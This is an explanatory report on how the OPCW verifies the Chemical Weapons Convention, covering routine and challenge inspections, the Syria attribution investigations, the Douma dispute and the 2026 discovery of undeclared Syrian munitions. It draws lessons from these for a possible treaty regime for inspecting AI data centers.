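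### How the OPCW chooses plants

In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 130 were at plants in the fourth category, where the concern is what the equipment could make. The rest were at 49 Schedule 2 plants, 11 Schedule 1 facilities and 10 Schedule 3 plants. Inspectors at an AI data center would start from much the same position as those at a fourth-category plant, because the hardware itself would not be illegal.

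The OPCW decides how often to inspect Schedule 2 plants based on risk, which depends on the chemical, the equipment and what inspectors found on their first visit. It selects Schedule 3 and other plants for inspection at random, weighting the selection by geography and what it knows about each site.

The treaty also limits how many inspections a country can receive each year in these last two categories combined. The limit is three plus 5 percent of the country's declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites could receive at most eight inspections a year. A country with 1,000 could receive at most 20, so each plant would be inspected, on average, no more than once every 50 years. Random selection still has some deterrent value because operators can't predict when their plant will be chosen, but coverage is much thinner than the IAEA's at a plutonium plant.

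OPCW members approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. As India (2025) pointed out, the 2027 figure only restores the number the OPCW carried out each year until a few years ago. In March 2026 the Director-General warned that rising travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries might prevent the OPCW from completing even the 210 planned for that year.

### From arrival to final report

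The OPCW gives 48 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a Schedule 2 plant, such as the larger ink maker, and five days' notice at a Schedule 3 or other plant. A state can reject individual inspectors when the OPCW first proposes them for its list, but it can't remove anyone from a team once it has received notice of an inspection.

The visit begins with a briefing of up to three hours on the plant's layout, activities, safety rules and confidential areas. Inspectors then have a right to unimpeded access to the site, within the terms of their mandate and any agreement covering the plant, according to India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. They can also question staff and examine records.

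At the ink maker, inspectors would check that the declaration was accurate, that the company was not diverting thiodiglycol and that nobody was making a Schedule 1 chemical. They would follow the thiodiglycol from the delivery bay through the storage tanks, pipes and reaction vessels to the waste. They would also compare invoices and stocks with production records. If the company had bought 15 tonnes and its ink accounted for only 12, it would have to explain the other three.

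Inspectors can also learn from a plant's equipment. The kind of air filtration that made UNSCOM suspicious of Iraq's supposed animal feed plant, for example, would be hard to explain at an ink factory. Inspectors can interview employees with company or government representatives present. Plant staff usually take any photographs and samples for the inspectors, so that they don't have to handle unfamiliar equipment.

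Inspectors have up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and 24 at a Schedule 3 or other plant, unless the state agrees to more. Within a day of finishing, they go through their preliminary findings with the hosts and leave a written copy. They complete a factual report within ten days. The state can add comments, and the report and any comments reach the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection. If something remains unclear, the Director-General asks the state to explain. The matter goes to the Executive Council if the answer doesn't resolve it or if the facts suggest a violation.

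### How the rules protect company secrets

Chemical companies worry most that an inspector will learn a valuable recipe. The treaty's Confidentiality Annex has the same legal force as its main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and a commission settles disputes over confidentiality. The OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) calls the organization's confidentiality policy essential because the inspections are so intrusive. The Director-General can discipline employees who leak secrets and, in serious cases, lift their legal immunity. But under the treaty the OPCW itself is not liable for a leak by its staff, which would not reassure a company that depends on a trade secret.

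The OPCW and the host government can negotiate a facility agreement for a particular plant. It specifies which areas inspectors may enter and how they will handle samples, and it can provide for keeping confidential papers at the plant instead of in The Hague. These agreements are the norm for Schedule 1 facilities and common for Schedule 2 plants, but for other plants the state has to ask for one.

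When inspectors need to go near something sensitive, the host state can use managed access, which lets it hide unrelated secrets while inspectors still answer their question. The rules for challenge inspections give the most detailed list of permitted measures. Staff may lock away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may also let in only one inspector, or let the team choose a few buildings at random instead of seeing them all. The state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hid is irrelevant, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway.

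Logging off a chemical plant's computers does little to hinder an inspection, because most of the physical evidence is in the tanks and pipes. It would hinder an inspection of an AI data center much more, because inspectors would be there to examine the computers themselves.

Chemical analysis can also protect secrets. Inspectors bring a portable instrument that separates a sample into its components and breaks each one into fragments, producing a pattern that can identify it. Software compares these patterns with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty. In "blinded" mode, it shows inspectors only the matches. At the ink maker's plant, inspectors would see that the sample contained thiodiglycol, which the company had already declared, but not the rest of the ink's formula.

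In blinded analysis, the software can identify only the chemicals in its library. A newly invented nerve agent might not produce a match, and the inspectors would not see the pattern that could have made them suspicious.

### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Routine inspections cover only declared plants. If a member state suspects a violation elsewhere, it can request a challenge inspection, even at a military site. It must name the site, say which rule it thinks the other state has broken and supply the information behind its suspicion.

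The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three quarters of all its members, 31 of the 41, find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The inspection goes ahead if the Council does nothing, so a great power can't block it alone the way it can block the renewal of a sanctions panel.

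*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives a timetable that counts time from the team's arrival at an airport or other entry point. Each entry is the deadline that applies to a site the state has not declared.

| Hours after arrival | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 before arrival | The Director-General tells the accused state and the Council which site it is |
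| 0 | Inspectors present their mandate |
| 12 | The state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 | The state accepts the boundary that the accuser drew or proposes a wider one |
| 36 | Inspectors reach the boundary, start watching the exits and can take air, soil and wipe samples just outside |
| 108 | The state lets them inside, under managed access |
| 192 | Inspectors leave, unless the state agrees to an extension |

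A state accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention can have five days between learning which site is under suspicion and letting inspectors in. At declared chemical plants, inspectors must reach the boundary within 24 hours and get inside after a briefing and discussion of at most three hours.

Chemical traces are hard to remove in five days. Inspectors can check trucks leaving the site, but the rules do not let them search people or private cars on the way out. A box of AI chips would fit in a car, and someone could delete computer records without leaving the building.

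The accuser may send an observer, who can advise the team but goes only where the accused state allows. Inspectors submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office. Within 20 days of the inspection, the accused state sees a draft of the final report and can ask the OPCW to withhold secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The final report is due within 30 days and must describe how well the state cooperated. The Council then decides whether there was a violation and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, the Council can consider making it pay for the inspection.

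### Why no state has requested one

No member requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States have often suspected violations, however. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested a challenge inspection.

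Fear of retaliation is one plausible reason. Iran could have responded by naming a secret American laboratory, and the United States would have needed 31 votes to stop that inspection. This fear explains the caution of countries with major military secrets better than that of other members, many of which have few sites worth naming in return. Managed access was also supposed to make the risk tolerable.

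The fear that inspectors will find nothing probably deters more countries from requesting an inspection. To make a convincing request, a government may have to reveal intelligence that exposes its source. If inspectors found nothing, the accused country would claim vindication, and the accuser might never know whether its intelligence was wrong or the other side had used the five days to clean up the site. The inspections in Iraq in 2002 and 2003 showed how hard it is to interpret an empty building.

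The best documented explanation is that governments have quieter ways to get help. The OPCW reports that they have asked for other kinds of missions instead, including in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. These requests often come from the country where someone used a chemical weapon, so the inspectors arrive at that country's invitation. After allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, the governments involved have held talks under the treaty's consultation rules. The Director-General said in March 2026 that the OPCW had no authority to act there on its own initiative.

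Such missions can confirm which poison someone used, but they don't let inspectors search a suspect's laboratories or warehouses. Victims of attacks have not needed challenge inspections because they had quieter channels, but that doesn't explain why no government has used a challenge inspection to look for a hidden stockpile.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states have not invoked challenge inspections when the violator was protected by a great power. That power can't veto the inspection, but it could later veto UN sanctions, so the accuser would take a political risk for little reward. After a chemical attack in Syria in April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed suspected weapons sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should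 have requested an inspection instead.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that an AI treaty should trigger inspections automatically when monitoring detects unusual computing activity, so that no government would have to make an accusation. Governments would have to agree in advance on what counts as unusual, which could be as hard as agreeing to inspections.

The unused right may still deter cheating, but that is difficult to test. Its credibility also depends on inspectors arriving quickly, and as of May 2025, 51 members had not designated an entry point and 20 had given no usable information on visas for inspectors. The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections. In the same month, 13 inspectors practised complex scenarios with live chemical agents in Slovakia.

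### The seven-year limit on staff

The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, compared with the IAEA's roughly 275 in the field. Most OPCW professionals can serve for only seven years. The members adopted this limit in 1999 on the principle that the OPCW should not offer a lifelong career. They apparently wanted to prevent a permanent bureaucracy and give people from more countries a turn.

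The limit forces out people who are hard to replace. Few chemists have handled real nerve agents, and fewer will do so now that states have destroyed all their declared stockpiles. New inspectors need months of training, and some of what a veteran knows, such as how a particular plant's managers avoid questions, may never be written down. The OPCW says the limit makes it hard to keep the right mix of specialists and affects training and knowledge transfer.

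OPCW members have made exceptions to the limit on staff tenure almost from the start. *Future Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (2006) let the Director-General keep some staff longer, until April 2012, as "a one-time measure, which does not set a precedent". Shortly before that deadline, OPCW (2011) revised the arrangement and again described it as a one-time measure.

Recent exceptions to the limit on how long staff can serve go further. In 2023 members allowed the Director-General to extend the contracts of up to ten people, one year at a time, for at most three years. In 2024 they renewed permission to rehire former inspectors, a practice the OPCW says has had a "noticeable positive impact". OPCW (2025) allows former staff, not just inspectors, to fill up to 20 posts at a time for a second seven-year term. They must normally have been away for at least three years and can return only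 once. Members will review this rule in 2027.

An AI inspectorate might benefit from some turnover, because technical knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. But it would need people who remembered how companies had tried to cheat, and it would struggle to recruit inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' salaries at the IAEA and the OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A limit on how long inspectors could serve would make the job even less attractive.

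### The budget and the American arrears

The OPCW's 2026 budget is €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). By late November 2026, a quarter of the year's funding had not arrived, mostly because the United States, the largest contributor, had not paid in full, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December.

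The missing quarter comes to about €21 million, more than twice the €8–9 million that members want the OPCW to hold in reserve for late payments. The treaty takes away a member's vote when it owes at least two full years of contributions, but that does not pay the inspectors in the meantime. The United States was able to halt much of their work without winning a vote at the OPCW or casting a veto in the UN Security Council.

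## Who used chemical weapons in Syria: from the UN mechanism to the OPCW team

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. According to Newsday, it joined to ward off airstrikes. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared a weapons program and gave up the chemicals it had listed. The OPCW verified the destruction of all the chemicals shipped out of the country in 2014 and of all 27 declared production facilities, but chemical attacks in Syria's civil war continued.

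Three separate tasks followed, and for most of the next decade different teams carried them out.

| Task | Team | What it had to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the declaration | OPCW Declaration Assessment Team, from 2014 | Whether Syria had declared its whole program |
| Fact-finding | OPCW Fact-Finding Mission, from 2014 | Whether someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon |
| Attribution | OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2015–2017; OPCW Investigation and Identification Team, from 2019 | Who had used it |

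One practical advantage of the division was that Assad's government could receive the Fact-Finding Mission without accepting any blame, because that team had no mandate to name a culprit. In June 2025, after Assad's fall, the OPCW put all three tasks under one Office of Special Missions, according to its *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026). A single office can more easily use papers from a weapons site to investigate an attack. But another government might be slower to discuss its declaration with an office that is also looking for culprits.

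### The joint mechanism and its end

On 7 August 2015 the Security Council, including Assad's most powerful ally, Russia, voted 15–0 to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism. Its mandate was for one year, which the Council later extended to November 2017. The mechanism could investigate only attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed or considered likely.

The UN mechanism had much stronger formal access rights than the North Korea panel, because the Security Council had already ordered Syria to give OPCW and UN personnel unfettered access to sites and people. Its investigators met officials in Damascus but rarely reached the attack sites, many of which were in opposition territory or near the fighting. They worked mainly from interviews, videos, laboratory results and the Fact-Finding Mission's files.

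The mechanism first examined nine cases. It blamed the Syrian government for chlorine attacks on Talmenes, Sarmin and Qmenas, and Islamic State for a mustard gas attack on Marea. It could not establish who was responsible for the other five. In October 2017 it blamed Islamic State for a second mustard gas attack, on Umm Hawsh, and the government for dropping sarin on Khan Shaykhun that April, killing more than 80 people.

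The investigators never visited Khan Shaykhun because they considered it too dangerous. They visited Shayrat, the airbase that the United States had named as the source of the attack, but took no samples there. Russia objected to both omissions and pointed out that people opposed to Assad had handled much of the evidence.

That criticism is fair for the witness statements and videos, but it applies less to the chemical evidence. Samples from Khan Shaykhun that the Syrian government itself supplied also contained sarin. Laboratories compared impurities in the sarin with those in a key ingredient from Syria's former stockpile and found that the sarin had most likely been made with ingredient from that stockpile. They could make the comparison only because chemical data on the stockpile still existed after it was destroyed.

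Russia vetoed an extension of the mechanism on 24 October 2017, two days before the Khan Shaykhun findings came out, arguing that the Council should read them before voting. It vetoed another draft on 16 November and a 30-day extension the next day. The first two drafts received eleven votes in favour and the last received twelve. Russia's own proposal would have kept the mechanism but required it to set aside its conclusion on Khan Shaykhun and investigate again at the site. Only four members supported that proposal, and the mechanism closed.

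### How the OPCW took over attribution

No OPCW member has a veto. In June 2018, at Britain's initiative, the members held a special conference in The Hague and voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's own staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The treaty requires two thirds of the votes cast, which in this case was 71. The Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later.

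Russia, China, Iran and Syria were among the governments that called the decision unlawful. They argued that the treaty set up a technical body to verify declarations and destruction, and that assigning responsibility for attacks was the Security Council's job. They said members should have amended the treaty if they wanted to give the OPCW a new power. An amendment fails if any member votes against it, so either Syria or Russia could have blocked it.

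Supporters relied on an article that makes the conference of members responsible for reviewing compliance and promoting the treaty's purpose. The treaty also instructs inspectors who investigate an alleged attack to report anything that might help identify the origin of the weapon. The 2018 decision used language from that instruction when it directed the team to identify perpetrators by reporting all information "potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons.

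The objection has some basis, because the treaty never mentions naming perpetrators. But the new team has narrower powers than its opponents implied. In its report on an attack at Kafr Zeita, the OPCW (2026) explains that the team cannot assign criminal responsibility or make a final finding that a state broke the treaty. The team establishes facts and passes them to the OPCW's members, the UN Secretary-General and a UN body that prepares case files for courts.

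The 2018 decision also applies outside Syria. Any member investigating a chemical attack on its own territory can ask the OPCW to help identify those responsible. Ukraine, which accuses Russia of such attacks, could make this request.

Opponents could not stop the team through the budget either. In November 2018 members approved the OPCW's 2019 budget by 99 votes to 27. But much of the work in Syria has depended on voluntary money. By March 2026 the trust fund for missions there had received contributions and pledges of €64 million from 28 countries and the European Union, but none from Russia or China. The fund protects the work from budget disputes but makes the OPCW dependent on governments that mostly opposed Assad.

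### Five reports in six years

The team has investigated seven attacks and published five reports.

| Report | Place and date of attack | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | The Syrian air force dropped sarin bombs on the first and last dates and a chlorine cylinder on a hospital on the second |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | A Syrian air force helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder |
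| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | A Syrian air force helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders, killing 43 people |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Islamic State fired mustard gas |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | A Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one chlorine cylinder |

The Ltamenah finding raised questions about the OPCW's earlier work. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out that the government used sarin three years after its declared stockpile was destroyed. The government must either have hidden some of its sarin or started making it again.

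For the first four investigations, Assad's government refused to let the team into Syria. The team could not compel anyone to give it evidence, so it depended on witnesses, governments and private groups that were willing to help. It could also use the OPCW's laboratories and whatever the Fact-Finding Mission had collected.

### The cylinder at Kafr Zeita

Witnesses said a helicopter flew over a valley outside Kafr Zeita, a town north of Hama, shortly after sunset on 1 October 2016. They heard an impact but no loud explosion, then smelled something like chlorine cleaning products. The gas spread from a cave system that an armed opposition group was using, about 300 metres from a hospital. It injured 35 people whom the team could name and affected dozens more, but nobody died.

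The team started its investigation in March 2024, more than seven years after the attack. It reviewed over 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples. Its best evidence was the yellow gas cylinder, which the Fact-Finding Mission had obtained in April 2017 and the OPCW had stored since. The team took twelve new samples from it in October 2024, by which time a temporary body might no longer have existed.

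The Assad government denied all chemical attacks, and the team considered whether someone had staged this one to discredit the government. In one version, the culprits brought an empty commercial cylinder to the valley and faked the damage and symptoms. In another, they moved a cylinder there from an earlier attack. The team examined the cylinder's metal and paint to test both versions.

Rust from the neck of the cylinder contained about seven times as much chloride as rust from its body. Chlorine leaves chloride behind, so this fits liquid chlorine pouring out of a break at the top.

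Researchers working for the OPCW team developed a method to detect a compound that forms when chlorine reacts with this type of paint. They found 21 times as much of it near the neck as on the body.

A photograph taken about 15 hours after the attack shows a red-brown surface on the broken brass valve. Chlorine removes zinc from brass and leaves copper behind. The valve's brass was 62 percent copper inside but about 95 percent at the surface. In a laboratory test, chlorine gas turned similar brass red-brown within 30 minutes. Bleach turned it black-green, and hydrochloric acid had browned it only slightly after a day.

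The valve's colour also helped to date the leak. Pictures from Saraqib show that the red-brown surface on the cylinder there changed visibly within two weeks, so the Kafr Zeita cylinder must have been exposed to chlorine recently. The team also knew of no other cylinder attack nearby at about the right time, which made the theory that the cylinder had been reused very hard to sustain.

The chemical evidence alone could not rule out that someone had carried a full cylinder into the valley and broken it open there, so the team used the cylinder's dents to test that possibility. A ballistics expert concluded from computer simulations that the cylinder had hit rocky ground nose first at about 120 metres per second (430 kilometres an hour). No building or slope nearby was high enough to produce that speed. Another expert simulated more than 40,000 drops and found that a drop from a helicopter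 above 550 metres could have caused the damage. A slow aeroplane flying very low could also have dropped the cylinder in theory, but its flight path would not have matched what witnesses described.

The weapon's design was another argument against staging. Metal remains near the point of impact came from a finned cradle that made the cylinder fall nose first. This was the first known attack with that design, which Syrian government forces later used repeatedly. A hoaxer would more likely have copied a weapon the government was already known to use.

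The evidence linking the helicopter to its base is weaker. The opposition flew no crewed aircraft, so the possible operators were Syria and Russia, which both flew this type of helicopter in the area. The team found nothing to suggest that the helicopter was Russian. It narrowed 13 airbases down to four that had the right helicopters, and then to Hama, relying mainly on witnesses. At least five of them were spotters, who watched for aircraft and listened to pilots' radio traffic to warn of attacks. The team also had a recording said to be of the pilot talking to flight control at Hama, but could not authenticate it.

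Syria's new government gave the team Hama's flight records in September 2025, and they list no helicopter taking off at the right time. Experts told the team that Syria might well have left a chemical mission out of its official records. That is plausible, but it means the records could not have counted much against the accusation, whatever they contained. An AI inspectorate would have similar trouble with a data center's own activity logs, since an operator could leave out a secret training run.

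The team based its conclusions on "reasonable grounds to believe", a standard that requires a sufficient and reliable body of information. UN commissions of inquiry commonly use this standard, which is lower than the proof a court needs to convict. The evidence that chlorine was dropped from the air on Kafr Zeita seems to meet it comfortably. The findings that the helicopter flew from Hama and that a particular unit controlled it depend more on testimony and on the pattern of other attacks.

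The team obtained the flight records because Syria cooperated with it for the first time. A team member first entered the country in February 2025, and the new president promised unfettered access. Security and logistical problems still kept the team from reaching Kafr Zeita before it finished its work. Its experts thought a visit would have added little after so many years and so much damage to the area.

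### The dispute over Douma

The Fact-Finding Mission reached Douma, near Damascus, much sooner, two weeks after the attack of 7 April 2018. Government forces had taken the town by then. Inspectors saw both cylinders where they lay and took samples. Yet the OPCW's findings on Douma have been more controversial than any of its others, partly because the United States, Britain and France had bombed Syria before the inspectors could start.

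In March 2019 the mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in Douma. Two months later, someone leaked a dissenting engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had visited the sites. He had compared the damage to the cylinders with the damage to the roofs, and thought it more likely that people had placed both cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them.

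WikiLeaks then published internal documents that supported different complaints. A second inspector, who had worked on the mission's early drafts, had protested in June 2018 that edits to a draft report overstated the evidence for chlorine. He pointed out that samples contained only tiny amounts of chlorinated compounds. According to leaked notes of a meeting that month, toxicologists also doubted that chlorine could explain the victims' rapid deaths and heavy foaming at the mouth.

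An inquiry commissioned by the OPCW reported in February 2020 that both men had breached their duty of confidentiality. It said Henderson had played only a minor supporting role and had written his assessment without authorization or access to all the evidence. The second inspector had left the OPCW before most of the analysis was done. Director-General Fernando Arias said the two were not whistleblowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views.

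The inquiry investigated the leaks, so it could not settle whether the cylinders had been dropped from the air. Henderson told a UN meeting in January 2020 that he stood by his work. That October, Russia invited José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, to speak to the Security Council in support of the dissenters, but other members voted not to hear him.

The Investigation and Identification Team gave a fuller answer in January 2023, after examining 66 witness statements and data from 70 samples. It tested the theory that people had placed the cylinders by hand, and had outside experts model the impacts and the spread of gas. It concluded that one cylinder had struck the roof of an apartment building, broken open and quickly filled the floors below with chlorine at very high concentrations, which would explain why people died so fast. The other cylinder broke through a second roof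 but leaked slowly, and affected only a few people who arrived later.

The team's explanation is more convincing than the claim that the attack was staged. It accounts for the deaths as well as the damage, and the Assad government never supplied concrete evidence for its version. The small amounts of chlorinated compounds are weaker evidence against a chlorine attack than they first appear, because chlorine gas disperses and reacts, and inspectors took their samples at least two weeks later. But the dissenters had a reasonable complaint about procedure. The OPCW took almost four years to answer their scientific objections properly, and it did so through another of its own teams. An early review by outside scientists, with the two inspectors taking part, might have persuaded more people.

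### The weapons found in 2026

Assad's fall in December 2024 gave the OPCW a chance to check a decade of its own work. In May 2026 its inspectors visited undeclared sites in northern coastal and central Syria with the new authorities' help. They found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, puts the number at more than 70. In *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, he adds that the teams also found ingredients for sarin, mixing equipment and hexamine. Syria used hexamine as an additive in its sarin, and investigators had found it in samples from earlier attacks.

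Some of the bombs were of the same type as those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council in June that the rockets matched the type used at Ghouta in 2013. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. The OPCW now has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved, but it had visited only a small share of them by late May.

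The discoveries leave little doubt that Syria's declaration was false, and they strengthen the earlier findings about sarin. At Khan Shaykhun, investigators had only fragments, including a filling cap they considered characteristic of Syrian chemical bombs. Finding whole bombs of that type in hidden Syrian stores makes it harder to argue that rebels built a device and set it off on the ground.

But finding a bomb in storage does not show who dropped a different one nine years earlier. Investigators would still need flight logs, orders or witnesses to identify a pilot or the officer who ordered the attack. The new documents may include some of this evidence. Syria says it has handed over more than 60,000 pages, and the OPCW has also interviewed former members of the weapons program. The bombs and rockets are even less relevant to Douma and Kafr Zeita, where the weapon was an industrial chlorine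 cylinder.

It may also matter when Syria made the munitions. If they date from before 2013, the government hid them when it joined the treaty, and if they are newer, it restarted production. Both would be serious breaches, but the second would mean that Syria could still make chemical weapons after international disarmament, not just that it had kept a hidden stockpile.

Russia urged caution about the finds. Its delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself" and was rushing to assign blame, according to the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*. The new Syrian government has an interest in incriminating the old one, and nobody guarded all the sites continuously after Assad fled. But forging this many weapons and a whole program's records would be extremely difficult, and OPCW inspectors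 were present at the sites.

Poor security is a more realistic worry than forgery. In early 2026 Syria's army began investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo. Israel had also bombed chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, to keep them from radical groups, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). In March 2026 the war between the United States, Israel and Iran forced OPCW staff to leave Syria for several weeks. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told the magazine that published Flatoff's article that he did not expect Syria's declaration ever to be completely accurate.

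### Why inspectors had not found them

OPCW inspectors had not believed Assad's declaration. From 2014 onwards they raised 26 issues with it, including large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that they could not account for. Only seven had been resolved by May 2026. Every month the inspectors told member states that the declaration could not be considered accurate and complete. UNSCOM, by contrast, had at first drawn favourable conclusions from Iraq's false accounts.

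A discrepancy in the paperwork or a trace of nerve agent could show the team that something was missing, but not where it was. To find out, the team needed help from the government, which decided which officials they could interview and which documents they saw. In 2021 the government stopped a series of consultations by refusing a visa to one of the team's experts. Much of the country was also too dangerous to visit. No member state requested a challenge inspection, and inspectors would still have needed to know where to look.

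Bombs and rockets are also easier to hide than a factory. More than 70 of them could fit in a few ordinary storerooms spread across a country with many military bases, so satellites would have had little chance of identifying the right buildings.

After the change of government, people who knew about the program could talk. Syria's UN ambassador credited the country's own experts with a leading role in the discovery. The authorities gave the OPCW 34 sealed boxes of documents in January 2026 and three more in March. Inspectors had made similar progress in Iraq after Hussein Kamel's defection. In both countries, inspectors already had good reasons for suspicion, but they could not establish the full extent of the program without access to insiders and archives.

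The OPCW's persistence still had consequences for Assad's government. In April 2021, members voted 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights, including its vote, after it ignored a 90-day deadline to declare the weapons used at Ltamenah and the rest of its stockpile. The OPCW could also start work quickly once Syria began cooperating, because it already had a list of unanswered questions. Its inspectors visited a dozen sites in and around Damascus in March and April 2025, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025).

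The new government inherited both the weapons and the suspension. Under the original terms, Syria could recover its rights only after it settled every outstanding issue, so a cooperative government could have stayed suspended because of gaps it might never be able to fill. In November 2025 members therefore authorized the Executive Council to restore the rights on the basis of progress. The suspension was still in force in late May 2026, and Türkiye told the Security Council in June that it was time to end it.

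By September 2026 Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In November OPCW Director-General Sabrina Dallafior praised the country's cooperation, according to Ibrahim's report for the Syrian state news agency, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026).

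## Inspecting the great powers themselves

Russia's vetoes did not stop the OPCW from investigating the Syrian government, but inspecting a great power is harder. The United States and China have most of the world's advanced AI computing power, and either could veto a Security Council resolution that sent inspectors to its data centers. Inspectors would therefore need both countries' consent. The great powers have consented to inspections before, at civilian nuclear plants, chemical weapons depots and missile bases, under rules they helped write.

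### Civilian nuclear plants by invitation

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, which are also the five permanent members of the Security Council. It does not oblige them to accept safeguards, but all five have made "voluntary offer" agreements that let the IAEA inspect some of their civilian facilities. The United States and Britain made the first offers in 1967, partly to answer objections from countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would burden only the nuclear industries of states without the bomb.

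Under the American agreement, the government gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, leaving out any with direct significance for national security. The agency chooses which of them to inspect, and the government can later remove a facility from the list. The IAEA inspects only a small fraction of the listed facilities because it has little money to spare and would learn little about the spread of nuclear weapons from a country that already has them.

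The agency's conclusions about the five states are therefore weak. For 2024 it reported only on material in "selected facilities". According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, it concluded that this material remained in peaceful use or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". That conclusion would still be true if a government had used the permitted procedure to move material from an inspected plant to its weapons program. In Japan, by contrast, the agency tries to account for all nuclear material.

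If the United States and China made similar offers for AI, inspectors could practise on real data centers, and other countries might accept inspections more readily. But inspectors could not work out how much computing power either country had in total, or what its unlisted data centers were doing.

### Destroying the chemical stockpiles

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes no exception for great powers. *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023) reports that Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000. The OPCW has verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes worldwide, so these two countries held well over 90% of all declared stocks.

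The treaty gives inspectors access to a destruction plant for as long as it is destroying weapons. OPCW teams therefore worked in rotation at the American and Russian plants, checking munitions as they arrived and watching in person or on camera until the chemicals were destroyed. Russia finished in September 2017. A plant in Kentucky destroyed the last American munition, a sarin rocket, on 7 July 2023, and OPCW (2023) confirmed the same day that no declared stockpile remained. The U.S. Department of Defense called this the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction.

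Both countries missed the original 2007 deadline. The United States was late partly because people living near the Kentucky depot wanted the army to neutralize the chemicals instead of burning them. Rozei reports that US officials worried that Iran, Russia and Syria would call the delay hypocritical. But because inspectors were at the plants, other members could see how much was left without relying on Washington's word.

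Both governments wanted to get rid of these weapons, which were old, dangerous to store and of little military use. Destruction is also easier to verify than restraint, because once inspectors had seen a shell destroyed, they never had to check on it again. An AI agreement would probably leave most chips running, so inspectors would have to keep checking how the owners used them.

Verified destruction also covers only the weapons a state declares. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone used a Novichok nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison but did not say who had made or used it.

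### Tear gas in Ukraine

In May 2024 the United States said that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops and had used tear gas as a weapon. Russia denies using chemical weapons. Wasil (2024) noted in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that the OPCW had not officially investigated the alleged violations.

The OPCW sent technical teams at Ukraine's request. It reported in November 2024 and February 2025 that samples from near the front line contained CS, a common tear gas. Police may use CS, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids it as a method of warfare, so the results suggested that someone had violated the convention. They did not confirm the more serious allegation about chloropicrin. Ukraine had collected the samples itself, although the OPCW checked how it had handled them.

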